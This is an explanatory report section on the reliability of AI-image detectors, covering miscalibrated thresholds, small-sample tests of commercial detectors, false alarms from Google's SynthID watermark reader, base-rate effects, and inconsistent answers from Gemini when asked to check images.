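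A detector that separates real from generated images well can still misclassify many of them if its threshold is wrong. FOX had an AUROC of 90.0% on images from Adobe Firefly but was only 58.7% accurate with the usual threshold of 0.5. Correcting the threshold requires labelled examples from the new generator, which the detector's user may not have.

Validation on familiar data does not reveal such problems. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained several versions of their detector that all reached 99.9% AUROC on images like those in the training set, but ranged from 95.0% to 99.7% on unfamiliar GenImage generators. The best version was the one they had chosen using a separate collection, Chameleon.

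Small tests can be misleading as well. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five commercial detectors on 15 real images. ScamAI's detector wrongly flagged six, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. Dennis Ng, ScamAI's co-founder, who co-wrote the study of 23 detectors, acknowledged that false alarms can happen and said detection tools generally need high-resolution images. Hive's and Sightengine's perfect results are weak evidence of a low error rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 18% of real images would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 15.

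### False alarms from a watermark reader

Full Fact (2026) reported a case of false alarms on 21 October. Google's SynthID detector had identified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them said they were not. They may not have known about every earlier edit, but Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the alarms were errors.

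The SynthID detector reads an invisible watermark that Google's generators add to the pixels of each image, rather than looking for artefacts. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark survives screenshots, resizing and compression. It was still readable in a widely shared hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell. OpenAI began adding the same watermark to its images in May 2026.

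A watermark reader should therefore avoid many of the false alarms described earlier, because neither a JPEG grid nor a smooth phone photograph contains the signature. But as with any test, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when watermarked images are rare. If one image in 10,000 has a watermark, a reader that recognises every watermarked image and wrongly flags one real photograph in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for each correct detection.

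Some errors may come from the chatbot that reports the result. Users can check images for the watermark through Google's Gemini. The Intercept (2026) did so three times with a doctored photograph posted by the White House. The first answer was that someone had altered the image with Google's AI tools, the second that it was authentic, and the third that Google's AI had not made it. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) describes contradictory answers about the same video file, with both false positives and false negatives.

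Even a correct negative result from a SynthID detector is weak evidence that an image is real, because images from generators that do not use SynthID lack its watermark.
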